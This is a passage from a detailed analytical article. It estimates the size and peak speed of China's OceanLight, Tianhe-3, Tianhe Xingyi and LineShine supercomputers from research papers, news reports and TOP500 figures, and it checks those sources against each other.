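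The writers then went further. They said that they liked "base 2 numbers" and thought that OceanLight probably had room for 160 cabinets:

160 cabinets × 1,024 processors × 14.03 teraflop/s = 2.30 exaflop/s

The Next Platform suggested that OceanLight might have 160 cabinets, for a peak of 2.3 exaflop/s, or 120, for a peak of 1.72 exaflop/s. The higher peak would put OceanLight ahead of Frontier. The Next Platform described both cabinet counts as hunches, and it cited no paper, photograph or informant for the 55 extra cabinets in the larger estimate.

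Scientists from the Wuxi centre were due to present a mixed-precision benchmark result of 5 exaflop/s on 40 million cores at the SC23 conference in 2023. The machine they described is large enough to account for this result. Forty million cores make about 102,600 processors, with a peak of 5.67 exaflop/s in half precision and 1.42 exaflop/s in double precision, so the result is 88% of the half-precision peak. The Next Platform took it as evidence of a larger machine. It halved the result to get a double-precision peak of 2.5 exaflop/s, then imagined a machine of 200 cabinets with a peak of 3 exaflop/s. But this processor runs four times as fast in half precision as in double, so halving the result overstates the double-precision peak.

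### Full-system runs from 2022 to 2025

Later teams gave better evidence of OceanLight's total size, because several of them stated that they had used the entire machine. In April 2022, *2^1296 Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method*, by Liang, Li and colleagues, reported a run on nearly 40 million cores, "measured on full system". The team had trained a neural network to find the lowest-energy state of a grid of interacting quantum particles. Several of its members had also worked on the earlier paper by Li and colleagues, and they had now expanded to the whole machine, as they had predicted there.

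*Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024) describes how Duan, Li and colleagues spent three weeks adapting a widely used American climate model to OceanLight. They were allocated computer time for half-scale and full-scale runs, and their largest run used 101,800 processors at what they called "full-system scale". One author works at the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, which designed the processor, and others work at the Wuxi centre, so they should know how big the machine is.

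Guo and colleagues simulated burning methane and oxygen at the extreme pressures inside a rocket engine. They used 98,304 processors and stated that the machine has 102,400. Jiang and colleagues used only 4,096 core groups, fewer than 700 processors, to calculate the properties of silicon and graphene, but their introduction gives the whole machine's peak as 1.5 exaflop/s. This table puts the papers in order. For papers without a stated peak per processor, the calculation uses 13.824 teraflop/s.

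| Paper | Processors used | Stated peak per processor (teraflop/s) | Implied peak of the processors used (exaflop/s) | Authors' description of the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | 81,667 | Not stated | 1.13 | Larger than their run |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | 107,520 | 14.1 | 1.52 | About 42 million cores |
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 | Up to about 102,600 | Not stated | 1.42 | Same as their run |
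| Fu and colleagues, 2023 | 58,333 | Not stated | 0.81 | Over 100,000 processors |
| Duan and colleagues, 2024 | 101,800 | 14 | 1.43 | Same as their run |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2024 | 683 | Not stated | 0.01 | Peak of 1.5 exaflop/s |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | 98,304 | 13.824 | 1.36 | 102,400 processors, so a peak of 1.42 exaflop/s |

These figures are hard to reconcile with 160 cabinets. A machine of that size would have 163,840 processors and 63.9 million cores, so the teams who reported full-system runs would have used less than two thirds of it. The simpler explanation is that OceanLight has 100 to 105 cabinets and that The Next Platform's hunch was wrong. The owner could instead be keeping a large section away from ordinary users, who would then describe the rest as the full system in good faith. But the owner would also have to hide that section from scientists at the Wuxi centre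 and at the institute that designed the processor, or those scientists would have to knowingly describe part of the machine as the whole in their papers.

The remaining discrepancy is much smaller, at 5,120 processors, or exactly five cabinets. The prize team used 107,520 processors, but Guo and colleagues counted only 102,400 in total. Recent dismantling alone can't explain the lower figure, because Liang and colleagues were already describing nearly 40 million cores as the full system five months after the prize, and 102,400 processors have 39.9 million. Perhaps the operators normally hold back five cabinets as spares or for their own use, and opened them for the prize run. The climate run used 101,800 processors, 600 fewer than 102,400, which is about what one would expect if a few hundred were out of order that day.

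### Checking the figures against each other

The paper by Guo and colleagues offers an unusually good test, because it contains enough numbers to derive the processor's speed without using the stated rating. In single precision their program sustained 438.9 petaflop/s, which they gave as 32.3% of peak:

438.9 petaflop/s ÷ 0.323 ÷ 98,304 processors = 13.8 teraflop/s per processor

The answer agrees with the processor's double-precision rating of 13.824 teraflop/s, which confirms that the processor is no faster in single precision. The mixed-precision result is also consistent, since 1.18 exaflop/s at 21.8% of peak implies a peak of about 55 teraflop/s per processor, four times the double-precision rating.

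The team also ran the program on Fugaku, whose specifications are public. It sustained 186.5 petaflop/s in single precision on 73,728 nodes, or 37.4% of peak, which implies a peak of 6.76 teraflop/s per node. Fugaku's double-precision peak is 537 petaflop/s across 158,976 nodes, or 3.38 teraflop/s per node, and its processors run twice as fast in single precision. The same calculation therefore gives the right answer for Fugaku. A third computer in the paper, the "LS pilot system", turned out to be important as a preview of LineShine.

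This sort of arithmetic also exposes mistakes, including a serious one in the flame paper. In the introduction, the mixed-precision figures are 316.5 petaflop/s for OceanLight and 1.18 exaflop/s for Fugaku, but they are reversed in the abstract, results and conclusion. The introduction is wrong, because the Fugaku nodes in the test have a half-precision peak of about one exaflop/s and could not have sustained 1.18. Someone who relied on it would conclude that OceanLight's processors are slower in half precision than they actually are in double.

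The same authors write that 98,304 processors are 98% of the machine, although they are 96% of 102,400. Calculating the total from 98% would give about 100,300 processors, some 2,000 too few. Fu and colleagues were even less accurate, describing 58,333 processors as 60% of the machine. That implies a total of about 97,200, which contradicts their own statement that it has over 100,000. The true share is 54 to 57%, which they probably rounded up. Percentages in research papers are often rough, so counts of processors or cores are a safer basis for estimating a machine's size.

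Some errors are wrong words, as when Duan and colleagues write that the Sunway supercomputer they used "precedes" TaihuLight. They clearly meant "succeeds", because the next sentence describes the processor as an upgrade of TaihuLight's, and their program ran on 40 million cores, about four times as many as TaihuLight has. A person who reads on will quickly notice the mistake, but a search program that extracts single sentences might record a machine that never existed.

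The prize paper contains a conversion error. Liu and colleagues estimate that their main circuit requires 2^76 operations and convert this to 7,558 exaflop, a unit of 10^18 operations. The correct figure is 75,558, about ten times as many. The error affects the estimate of how long the full calculation would take, but not the speed or size of the machine.

Journalists added their own errors. The Next Platform gives the number of processors in the largest run as 107,520 in one paragraph and 107,250 in another. Only the first agrees with the core count, since 107,250 processors would have 41,827,500 cores. Its 2023 article rates a single processor at 14.03 petaflop/s instead of teraflop/s, which is a thousand times too high. These errors are easy to correct while the original papers are available, but similar ones would be harder to spot in the figure for OceanLight's power consumption, because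 an article is the only source for it.

The published figures aren't fully independent, though. Most of the researchers presumably took the processor's peak from the same technical manual, so an error there would affect all their figures. Many of them also belong to a few overlapping groups at Tsinghua University, the University of Science and Technology of China and the Wuxi centre. The measured speeds limit how far off the manual could be, because the prize run averaged 11.2 teraflop/s per processor in single precision, and a processor's peak can't be lower than the speed it sustains.

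### What the papers leave open

OceanLight's processor count is uncertain by about 5%. With 102,400 to 107,520 processors, it has a double-precision peak of 1.42 to 1.51 exaflop/s. The count may have changed since the last of these papers, because owners repair and extend their machines.

The papers don't settle whether OceanLight is in Wuxi or in Qingdao, about 500 kilometres to the north. Several of the prize paper's authors work at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, but scientists can use a supercomputer remotely, so an author's address is poor evidence of where the machine is. Other papers have authors in Qingdao. Liang and colleagues include staff of both the Wuxi centre and Qingdao's Pilot National Laboratory for Marine Science and Technology, and Jiang and colleagues include two people affiliated with Laoshan Laboratory, also in Qingdao. A marine laboratory has no obvious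 interest in quantum magnets, so its staff may have joined the project because the laboratory houses or runs the computer. That would favour Qingdao, but they could also have contributed as programmers.

There might be two machines of the same design, one in each city, which would explain why one team used 107,520 processors and another counted only 102,400. But none of the papers mentions a second machine, and five cabinets held in reserve would explain the difference just as well.

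The papers also contain no Linpack score. If OceanLight achieved a share of its peak performance within the range of the listed exascale machines, it would score between 0.72 and 1.24 exaflop/s. At TaihuLight's 74% of peak, a machine with 102,400 processors would score 1.05 exaflop/s. The informants reported the same score, but they gave it alongside a peak of 1.3 exaflop/s, so the match may be a coincidence.

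## The Tianhe successor: a known processor in unknown numbers

Research papers give both the processor's speed and the number of processors for OceanLight. They document the speed of Tianhe-3's processor just as well, but the number of processors is much less certain, because most papers leave it out and the one that gives it also states a peak speed inconsistent with that number. Journalists have also confused Tianhe-3 with Tianhe Xingyi, a much smaller machine in Guangzhou.

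### The MT-3000

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, designs the Tianhe computers. The latest generation uses NUDT's MT-3000 processor, also called the Matrix-3000. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how the processor works in *Programming Bare-Metal Accelerators with Heterogeneous Threading Models*. All but one of them are at NUDT, and they wrote the software that programmers use on the chip.

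The MT-3000 combines an ordinary processor and an accelerator on one chip. The ordinary processor's 16 general-purpose cores run at 2.0 gigahertz, handle the operating system and hand out work. The accelerator has 1,536 arithmetic cores and 96 control cores, all running at 1.2 gigahertz. Each control core directs 16 arithmetic cores, which carry out the same instruction at the same time on different numbers. The accelerator is divided into four clusters, each with its own memory. Cores in one cluster can't access another cluster's memory, so the general-purpose cores have to move data between clusters.

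Fang and colleagues rate the chip at 11.6 teraflop/s in double precision. Most of that follows from the design. An accelerator core has three arithmetic units, and each can do a multiplication and an addition in every cycle:

1,536 cores × 3 units × 2 operations × 1.2 billion cycles per second = 11.06 teraflop/s

The control cores presumably supply the remaining 5%. At its stated efficiency of 45.4 gigaflop/s per watt, the chip would draw about 256 watts at full speed.

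NUDT also built a small prototype computer from these chips. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (Lu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives its peak as 12 petaflop/s and its Linpack result as 80% of that. The Next Platform found more exact figures in an NUDT paper, which lists 1,024 nodes, a peak of 11.88 petaflop/s and a Linpack result of 82.1% of peak. With one chip per node, 1,024 chips at 11.6 teraflop/s each come to 11.88 petaflop/s, which matches the listed peak.

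They also show that The Next Platform was wrong to argue, in February 2024, that 11.6 teraflop/s was the chip's Linpack score and 12.87 its true peak. With that peak per chip, the prototype's peak would have been 13.2 petaflop/s. The cores also couldn't reach 12.87 at the stated clock speed, because the accelerator would top out at 11.75 teraflop/s even if every control core did as much arithmetic as an accelerator core.

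### From a reported speed to a number of chips

At 11.6 teraflop/s each, about 86,200 MT-3000s make an exaflop/s. The same division shows how many chips each of the reported peaks would require, and the efficiency figure shows how much power those chips would draw:

| Reported peak of Tianhe-3 (exaflop/s, double precision) | Origin of the figure | MT-3000s needed | Power for the chips alone (megawatts) |
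|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Anonymous source, October 2021 | 112,000 | 29 |
| 1.7 | Kahaner, November 2021 | 147,000 | 37 |
| 2.05 | Rumour, November 2023 | 177,000 | 45 |

None of these is impossible, but the highest would be an expensive machine to run, because its chips alone would draw more power than LineShine did during its Linpack run.

The Next Platform sketched such a machine, with 160,000 chips in 625 cabinets, to match the rumoured peak, but it mistakenly rated each chip at 12.87 teraflop/s. At the correct rating, those chips have a combined peak of 1.86 exaflop/s, so the machine would need about 17,000 more to match the rumour.

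The rumoured Linpack score of 1.57 exaflop/s is also a little high for this design. It is 77% of the peak, while the designers expected only about 75% from a system of 100 cabinets, according to The Next Platform. With 256 chips per cabinet, as in the sketch, that system would have a peak of only 0.3 exaflop/s. Linpack efficiency fell from 90% on one chip to 82% on 1,024, and it would normally fall further on a machine seven times the size of that 100-cabinet system. This is a mild objection, because engineers can improve a network or tune the benchmark, and LineShine reaches 80%.

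The table is based on the assumption that Tianhe-3 uses the MT-3000, but in 2021 Kahaner said that the machine paired a Chinese Arm processor, the Phytium 2000+, with a separate accelerator, the Matrix 2000+, according to Data Center Dynamics. An earlier Tianhe prototype used those parts. A similar prototype appears on Graph500, a ranking of how fast computers search through networks of linked data. The 2021 entry, a "Tianhe Exascale Prototype Upgrade System" in Tianjin, has 2,048 nodes with a processor called the FT-2000V. Kahaner's informant may have known the new machine's speed and assumed that it used the prototype's processors. But if the informant was wrong about the processors, he or she might also have been wrong about the speed.

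### The largest runs and a stated total

Scientists who use the MT-3000 usually call their computer the "new-generation Tianhe". Like OceanLight's users, they report how much of the machine they used, but most of their runs were small.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) simulated the particles inside atomic nuclei on 4,521,984 cores (*Large-Scale Parallelization and Optimization of Lattice QCD on Tianhe New Generation Supercomputer*). That is exactly 2,944 times 1,536, so they evidently counted the accelerator cores of 2,944 chips. Li, Li and colleagues, mostly staff at the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, ran a somewhat larger simulation of hot gas in a fusion reactor on 3,840 nodes with a combined peak of 45 petaflop/s (*Heterogeneous Programming and Optimization of Gyrokinetic Simulation Code on Tianhe Supercomputer*).

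Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, used 8,192 nodes to simulate how nuclear reactor steel ages. Those nodes have a combined peak of 95 petaflop/s, slightly below the 100.7 petaflop/s that TOP500 lists for the upgraded Tianhe-2. This paper alone therefore does not show that Tianhe-3 is faster than its predecessor.

A much larger experiment raises the minimum, provided that it ran on the same type of machine. A team testing a program for graph processing, which analyses networks such as the links between web pages, used up to 79,024 nodes and more than 1.2 million processor cores. That works out at about 16 cores per node, the number of general-purpose cores on an MT-3000 (79,024 × 16 = 1,264,384). Very few computers anywhere have had so many nodes with so few cores in each, so this was probably the new Tianhe. If so:

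79,024 processors × 11.6 teraflop/s = 0.917 exaflop/s

That peak falls 8% short of exascale.

Han and colleagues also describe the whole machine. They call it Tianhe-3 and write that it has "more than 110,000 nodes", each built around one MT-3000, and a double-precision peak of 1.6 exaflop/s. They rate the chip at up to 11.5 teraflop/s, marginally below NUDT's figure. Their numbers don't multiply out:

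110,000 processors × 11.5 teraflop/s = 1.27 exaflop/s

A peak of 1.6 exaflop/s would take about 139,000 chips at their rated speed, which is "more than 110,000", but hardly anyone would describe it that way. About 110,000 chips could reach that peak if they ran at about 1.5 gigahertz instead of the rated 1.2, but Han and colleagues don't suggest this.

The two figures may come from different places or different years. The peak of 1.3 exaflop/s reported in October 2021 would require a little over 110,000 chips, while 1.6 exaflop/s is closer to Kahaner's 1.7. Perhaps NUDT enlarged the machine and the node count is out of date.

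Han and colleagues also used OceanLight, which they list at 107,520 nodes and 1.5 exaflop/s. Both numbers match the 2021 prize paper, so the team probably copied at least some of its specifications from earlier publications. They work at Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Sun Yat-sen University, not at NUDT or the Tianjin centre, and their largest run used at most 7% of the machine. They could have got the Tianhe-3 figures from its operators or from the same reports that they now seem to confirm.

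The node count is still the best published evidence of Tianhe-3's size. Either version of the total puts the peak above an exaflop/s, and the graph experiment makes a machine of this scale believable. The designers' projection and the prototype's result put Linpack performance at 75% to 82% of peak, so a machine with a peak of 1.27 to 1.6 exaflop/s would score between 0.95 and 1.31 exaflop/s. The papers are therefore consistent with the claim that Tianhe-3 passed an exaflop/s on Linpack, but they don't establish it.

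### Tianhe Xingyi and what had doubled

On 6 December 2023, at a conference in Guangzhou, the city's National Supercomputing Center unveiled a new computer, Tianhe Xingyi. The center published no benchmark. Many reports said that the machine was twice as fast as Tianhe-2.

Taken literally, "twice as fast" could mean a peak of about 110 petaflop/s, double Tianhe-2's original 54.9, or about 200 petaflop/s, double its upgraded 100.7. Even the higher figure is less than a sixth of the lowest peak that anyone had reported for Tianhe-3. The Next Platform concluded that something had been "lost in translation", because a 200-petaflop/s machine wouldn't break any records.

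Something had indeed been lost, but the correct figure was lower, not higher. The announcement, which survives in Tencent News' *远超“天河二号”!新一代国产超算系统“天河星逸”在广州发布* (2023), doesn't say that the computer's total speed had doubled. It lists four things that had: general CPU computing, the network, storage and application services. Most of Tianhe-2's speed came from accelerators, so its CPUs are a much lower baseline. In the upgraded machine, each of 17,792 nodes has two 12-core Intel processors, and each core can complete eight operations per cycle at 2.2 gigahertz:

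17,792 nodes × 24 cores × 8 operations × 2.2 billion cycles per second = 7.5 petaflop/s

Twice that is only 15 petaflop/s. The word used in the announcement, 倍增, can mean "multiply" as well as "double", so the gain may have been larger.

The actual figure appeared six months later in a flyer for a training session at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). The Guangzhou centre's branch in the Nansha district helped to organise the session, and the centre's staff gave the main talks. According to HKUST's *新壹代國產超算系統「天河星逸」宣講及培訓會* (2024), the first phase of Tianhe Xingyi has a double-precision peak of 30 petaflop/s. That is four times the peak of Tianhe-2's CPUs but less than a third of the upgraded Tianhe-2's total. The flyer also repeats the claim about doubling almost word for word, so the claim cannot refer to total speed.

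For AI, the flyer gives a speed of 300 "Pops", or 300 × 10^15 operations per second, without stating the precision. Even this higher figure is below an exaflop/s.

The Guangzhou centre completed a second-phase upgrade of the machine in 2025, according to HKUST's *新一代國產超算系統「天河星逸」二期升級宣講會* (2025), a flyer for another session that October. The flyer offers free trial time on CPUs or GPUs, and one of the talks was about training an AI model on Xingyi's GPUs, but it gives no speeds. The upgrade would have had to multiply the original peak by more than 40 to reach even 1.3 exaflop/s, and nothing in the flyer suggests growth on that scale. But GPUs can add a lot of speed quickly, so the 30 petaflop/s from 2024 is no longer a safe estimate of the current total.

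### One machine or two

The idea that Xingyi is Tianhe-3 began as a guess. On the day of the announcement, The Next Platform suggested that the new computer used the MT-3000, but called this "our own extrapolation" and said it was waiting for confirmation. By February it was treating the two as very likely the same machine.

Tom's Hardware then repeated the guess in a headline, *China uses mysterious homegrown chips for new Exaflop-class supercomputer*. Lockwood, a specialist whose supercomputer notes many in the field consult, lists "Tianhe-3 / Tianhe Xingyi" as one exascale-class machine in Guangzhou with an unknown number of MT-3000s, and his page cites The Next Platform's February article for the processor. These accounts therefore add no independent evidence that the machines are the same.

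The Next Platform's first article already quoted evidence to the contrary, a 2023 procurement notice from a Chinese buyer seeking 360,000 node-hours on a computer with MT-3000 processors. The buyer said it was skipping competitive bids because only the Tianjin centre could provide such a computer. The notice shows that a working MT-3000 system was available in Tianjin before Xingyi's announcement. It doesn't rule out MT-3000s in Guangzhou, because Xingyi did not open to users until 2024.

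Official statements also place the new Tianhe outside Guangzhou. NUDT's *Tianhe supercomputer tops GreenGraph 500 Big Data and Small Data ranking* (2024) reports that Tianhe systems in Tianjin and Changsha came first in two rankings of energy-efficient graph processing. *Tianhe Supercomputer Tops World Ranking Again* (2025), from Tianjin's economic development zone (TEDA), reports another first place and credits the "new-generation Tianhe" to NUDT, the Tianjin centre and other institutions. Neither links it to Guangzhou. Because these rankings reward efficiency, an entrant can do well using a small part of a computer, so the results don't reveal the full computer's size.

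The strongest evidence that Tianhe-3 and Xingyi are separate machines is the difference in scale. Han and colleagues put Tianhe-3's peak at 1.6 exaflop/s, more than 50 times the 30 petaflop/s of Xingyi's first phase. Even the 8,192 nodes they used have a combined peak three times Xingyi's.

The nodes also appear to differ. According to HKUST, a Xingyi node has 64 cores and 512 gigabytes of memory, while an MT-3000 node has 16 general-purpose cores and 128 gigabytes. Both Xingyi figures are exactly four times as large, so a Xingyi node could contain four MT-3000s. This seems unlikely, because the announcement stressed general CPU computing and a "multi-core" processor, and none of the papers describes such a node. Even if it were true, Xingyi's first phase would contain only about 2,600 of the chips, far too few for it to be Tianhe-3.

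Tianhe-3 and Tianhe Xingyi are therefore almost certainly two computers. An anonymous reader of The Next Platform said the same in 2024, describing the Guangzhou machine as a "mini me" of one-tenth scale and placing Tianhe-3 "far north". By the published figures, the Guangzhou machine is less than one-tenth the scale of Tianhe-3.

It is less certain that all of Tianhe-3 is in Tianjin. The Tianjin staff's paper shows only that they had access to at least 3,840 nodes. Han and colleagues describe the machine with more than 110,000 nodes without naming a city, and NUDT also has a Tianhe system in Changsha. Tianjin is still the most likely site, since the 2021 reports named it and its supercomputing centre helped develop the new generation, but nobody has published evidence that all the nodes are there.

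The confusion did not affect the rumour of 2.05 exaflop/s. The Next Platform first published that figure in November 2023, when it still placed Tianhe-3 in Tianjin and nobody had announced Xingyi. Xingyi's modest size is therefore no reason to reject the rumour, but the figure is still open to doubt because it has no identified source and exceeds the peak given by Han and colleagues by more than a quarter.

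### Why there is less to go on than for OceanLight

Several teams, some with inside knowledge, described OceanLight's full size, and their processor counts agree to within about 5%. Tianhe-3's total comes from a single paper by Han and colleagues, who are outsiders, and the paper's two figures differ by about a quarter. If their source was unreliable, the best remaining evidence is a graph experiment whose processor has to be inferred from a core count. Without that experiment as well, the minimum drops to 95 petaflop/s.

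The hardware probably explains part of the difference, because scientific programs are hard to adapt to the MT-3000. No operating system runs on the accelerator, and programmers have to move data in and out of its small, fast memories themselves. The main memory is also slow relative to the processor. Lu and colleagues put its actual speed at about 120 gigabytes per second, so a program has to perform nearly 100 operations on each byte it fetches to keep the chip busy. Li and colleagues at the Tianjin centre put the requirement at 145 operations per byte. The equivalent figure for OceanLight's processor is about 45.

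Li and colleagues' fusion program shows how far ordinary scientific software is from that. Its most demanding routines originally did 0.75 to 2 operations per byte. The team rewrote them to recalculate values instead of storing them, sorted the simulated particles so that neighbours would use the same data, and merged several routines into one that does 106 operations per byte. The rewritten routines ran 11 to 16 times as fast on the accelerator as on the general-purpose cores. The whole program ran only 4.2 times as fast, because the parts the team had not moved to the accelerator now took most of the time.

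A team that wants a prize-worthy result from the full machine has to do all this before it can work on the network. According to Lu and colleagues, most applications on the new Tianhe are still in traditional fields such as molecular dynamics, and AI programs leave much of the hardware idle. Their paper describes the processor in detail but gives a peak speed only for the 12-petaflop/s prototype, even though one co-author, Depei Qian, used to give the public talks on China's exascale programme.

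## LineShine: testing the papers against the official entry

Unlike the owners of OceanLight and Tianhe-3, LineShine's owner has submitted an official entry, so outsiders can check what they inferred from the papers. Scientists mentioned a small version of LineShine in a paper in August 2025 and described the large one in papers from April 2026. LineShine entered the TOP500 in June 2026.

### The official answer

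TOP500 lists LineShine with 13.79 million cores running at 1.55 gigahertz, a double-precision peak of 2.736 exaflop/s and a Linpack result of 2.198 exaflop/s. The Linpack result is about 21% higher than El Capitan's, as *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (People's Daily, November 2026) noted. LineShine was the first computer to sustain two exaflop/s on Linpack, according to *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (Xinhua, 2026).

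LineShine has no GPUs. Each of its 22,680 nodes contains two LX2 processors, and each LX2 has 304 cores in eight clusters of 38. Each cluster physically has 40 cores, but two are switched off, according to Cozma (2026) in *TOP500 at ISC’26*. Chipmakers often do this so they can use chips with a few faulty cores. Each processor has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package and 256 gigabytes of slower DDR5 memory.

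Most of the speed comes from a matrix unit in every core. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) explains how it works. The unit takes two short lists of numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and adds the products to a running table. In double precision each list holds eight numbers, so one instruction performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions. If a core completes one such instruction per cycle, then:

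304 cores × 128 operations per cycle × 1.55 billion cycles per second = 60.3 teraflop/s

Dongarra gives the same speed per processor in his June 2026 report, and 45,360 processors at that speed come to 2.74 exaflop/s, in line with the listed peak.

The Linpack result also fits a machine of this size. Dongarra reports that the run solved 37,647,359 equations, which takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or four and a half hours at the listed speed. The equations' coefficients alone fill 11.3 petabytes, slightly less than the 11.6 petabytes of DDR5 in 22,680 nodes. With only 20,480 nodes, the number in most of the research papers, the operators would have had to keep some of the coefficients in HBM and reach 89% of peak, a higher share than any other exascale machine on the list reached.

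The official record also has small mistakes. Dongarra's comparison table gives LineShine 13,698,720 cores, about 90,000 fewer than the TOP500 lists. His total equals 604 cores for each of 22,680 nodes, but the same table has 608 cores per node. Using 608 gives a total of 13,789,440, which matches the TOP500.

### One cabinet in August 2025

LineShine first appeared in the paper by Guo and colleagues that also described OceanLight. Besides OceanLight and Fugaku, they tested their flame simulation on a machine they called the "LS pilot system". It had 256 nodes, each with two LX2 processors and "over 256" cores. They described the memory layout and mentioned the matrix unit, but named no owner or city and gave no peak speed. None of them worked at the Shenzhen centre.

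They wrote that their program reached 29.4% of the pilot's peak but didn't give its speed in FLOP/s. They gave both numbers for OceanLight, so a reader could divide the speed by the percentage to get the processor's peak, but couldn't do the same for the LX2.

In January 2026 *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a paper about simulating charged particles, supplied most of what was missing. It put "over 256 cores" in each processor, where Guo and colleagues had put them in each node. It also gave the size of the matrix unit's table, eight by eight, and a clock speed of at least 1.3 gigahertz. A reader could now calculate a minimum:

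256 cores × 128 operations per cycle × 1.3 billion cycles per second = 42.6 teraflop/s

This minimum is 71% of the true figure, but it depends on the matrix unit completing one instruction per cycle, which the paper doesn't state. It does report that the matrix unit is about four times as fast as the core's vector instructions, which work on single lists of numbers. A vector instruction on eight numbers performs 16 operations. If a core completes two of these instructions per cycle, the matrix unit performs 128 operations per cycle, as in the calculation. If a core completes only one, which a careful reader would also have had to allow for, the matrix unit performs 64 and the minimum drops to 21.3 teraflop/s.

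Either way, the pilot looked unremarkable. At the processor's true speed, the pilot's 512 processors had a peak of 30.9 petaflop/s, about a quarter of TaihuLight's. Dongarra's report shows that a LineShine cabinet holds 256 nodes, so the pilot was the size of one cabinet, or 1.1% of the final machine. The builders probably tested one cabinet before committing to the rest. A close reader of these papers could learn a lot about the processor but could not have known how large the next machine would be.

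### 20,480 nodes in April and May 2026

The Shenzhen centre unveiled LineShine in April 2026, according to *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026). In the same month Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, described training an AI model that predicts the forces between atoms. They had used 20,480 LineShine nodes, and they gave the LX2's exact core count and its double-precision peak:

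20,480 nodes × 2 processors × 60.3 teraflop/s = 2.47 exaflop/s

The paper also gives enough information to check the processor's speed. Its program reached 1.2 exaflop/s in single precision, or 24.41% of peak, which implies a peak of 120 teraflop/s per processor. That is almost exactly twice the double-precision figure, as expected, since the LX2 runs twice as fast in single precision.

Three members of the team, Zhuoqiang Guo, Guangming Tan and Weile Jia, had also written the flame paper, so someone who had followed their work since August could have immediately connected the pilot to the large machine. Another member was Lu Yutong, LineShine's chief designer and the director of the Shenzhen centre.

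On 5 May, Ling (2026) reported in *China targets top spot in supercomputing with fully domestic, CPU-only machine* that LineShine's designers meant it to surpass El Capitan. Four days later, *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) described another run on 20,480 nodes, which trained a model to reconstruct heavily compressed satellite images. Lu co-authored this paper too.

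Other users were still discreet. *POLAR-PIC* (2026), another April paper about charged particles, describes only an "LS pilot system" with "over 256 cores" per processor and gives no indication of LineShine's size.

### Scoring the estimates

The table compares what a reader could have worked out at each stage with the official figures. All speeds are in double precision.

| Quantity | Pilot papers, August 2025 to January 2026 | Papers of April and May 2026 | Official figures, June 2026 |
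|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 256 | 20,480 | 22,680 |
| Cores per processor | Over 256 | 304 | 304 |
| Clock speed (gigahertz) | At least 1.3 | Not stated | 1.55 |
| Peak per processor (teraflop/s) | At least 21.3 or 42.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Total cores | Over 131,000 | 12.45 million | 13.79 million |
| Peak of the machine (exaflop/s) | At least 0.01 or 0.02 | 2.47 | 2.736 |
| Linpack (exaflop/s) | No useful estimate | 1.83 to 2.03 | 2.198 |

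The Linpack estimate for April and May uses the two most obvious comparisons, TaihuLight and Fugaku, which also have no GPUs and reach 74% and 82% of their peaks, respectively. At either percentage, LineShine would score above El Capitan's 1.809 exaflop/s. An outsider could therefore have predicted about two months ahead that LineShine would take first place if its owner entered it. The predicted score would have been 8 to 17% too low, mostly because the node count was too low.

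Power consumption was harder to estimate, because the papers did not give it. According to ServeTheHome, a speaker at a Chinese supercomputing forum earlier in 2026 said that each LX2 draws 690 watts. At that rate, the 40,960 processors in the papers would draw 28 megawatts. The whole machine has 45,360 processors, which account for about 31 of its 42.2 megawatts, so the memory, network and other parts add roughly a third to the processors' consumption. The estimates of Tianhe-3's power are also for chips alone, so its true consumption is probably higher by a similar share.

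### What "the full machine" meant

The papers were right about the processor but understated the number of nodes by about 10%. The error is small, but Zhou and colleagues called their 20,480 nodes "the full machine", and Zhang and colleagues wrote that they had measured on the "full-scale system". Lu, who designed LineShine, is an author on both papers.

The machine may have grown between April and June. The 20,480 nodes fill exactly 80 cabinets, so perhaps only 80 were ready when the teams did their runs. Alternatively, the operators may have opened 80 cabinets to users and kept the others as spares or for their own tests. Dongarra describes many of the programs that had run on LineShine by June, and none with a stated node count used more than 20,480.

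The builders had apparently planned for more than 80 cabinets. Wccftech's *China’s LineShine Supercomputer To Hit 2 ExaFlops With 47,000 CPUs*, which describes the machine as still to come, gives a number of processors only 4% above the final 45,360. On this point a news article was closer to the truth than the research papers. (It also mentions a "pilot verification system" of 100 servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors. This can't be the LS pilot system, which used the LX2.)

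Even the official count probably leaves out some hardware. Dongarra and ServeTheHome both put the number of cabinets at about 90, and 90 full cabinets would hold 23,040 nodes, 360 more than the TOP500 entry implies. A supercomputer's size is slightly ambiguous even to its owner, who must decide whether to count spare nodes and nodes under repair.

The LineShine undercount matters for OceanLight because the estimate of OceanLight's total size relies on teams who wrote that they had used the full system. If their counts were short by the same share as LineShine's, OceanLight would have 113,000 to 119,000 processors instead of 102,400 to 107,520, and a peak of about 1.6 exaflop/s instead of 1.4 to 1.5. Even the higher count is far below the 163,840 processors in The Next Platform's 160-cabinet estimate. One machine is weak evidence for correcting the estimate of another, but LineShine shows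 that "full system" can leave out a tenth of the hardware.

Some papers gave only lower bounds even after the official entry. In September 2026, *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) gave LineShine "over 20,000" nodes and "over 2.5" exaflop/s, while *CerebroSim* (2026) gave the exact node count, 22,680. Both lower bounds are correct, but the exact node count is 13% above 20,000. Han and colleagues similarly gave Tianhe-3 "more than 110,000 nodes". If the true number is also 13% higher, Tianhe-3 has about 125,000 nodes and a peak of 1.43 exaflop/s. That would remove about half of the gap between the peak implied by 110,000 nodes and their stated peak of 1.6 exaflop/s.

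### How readers went wrong

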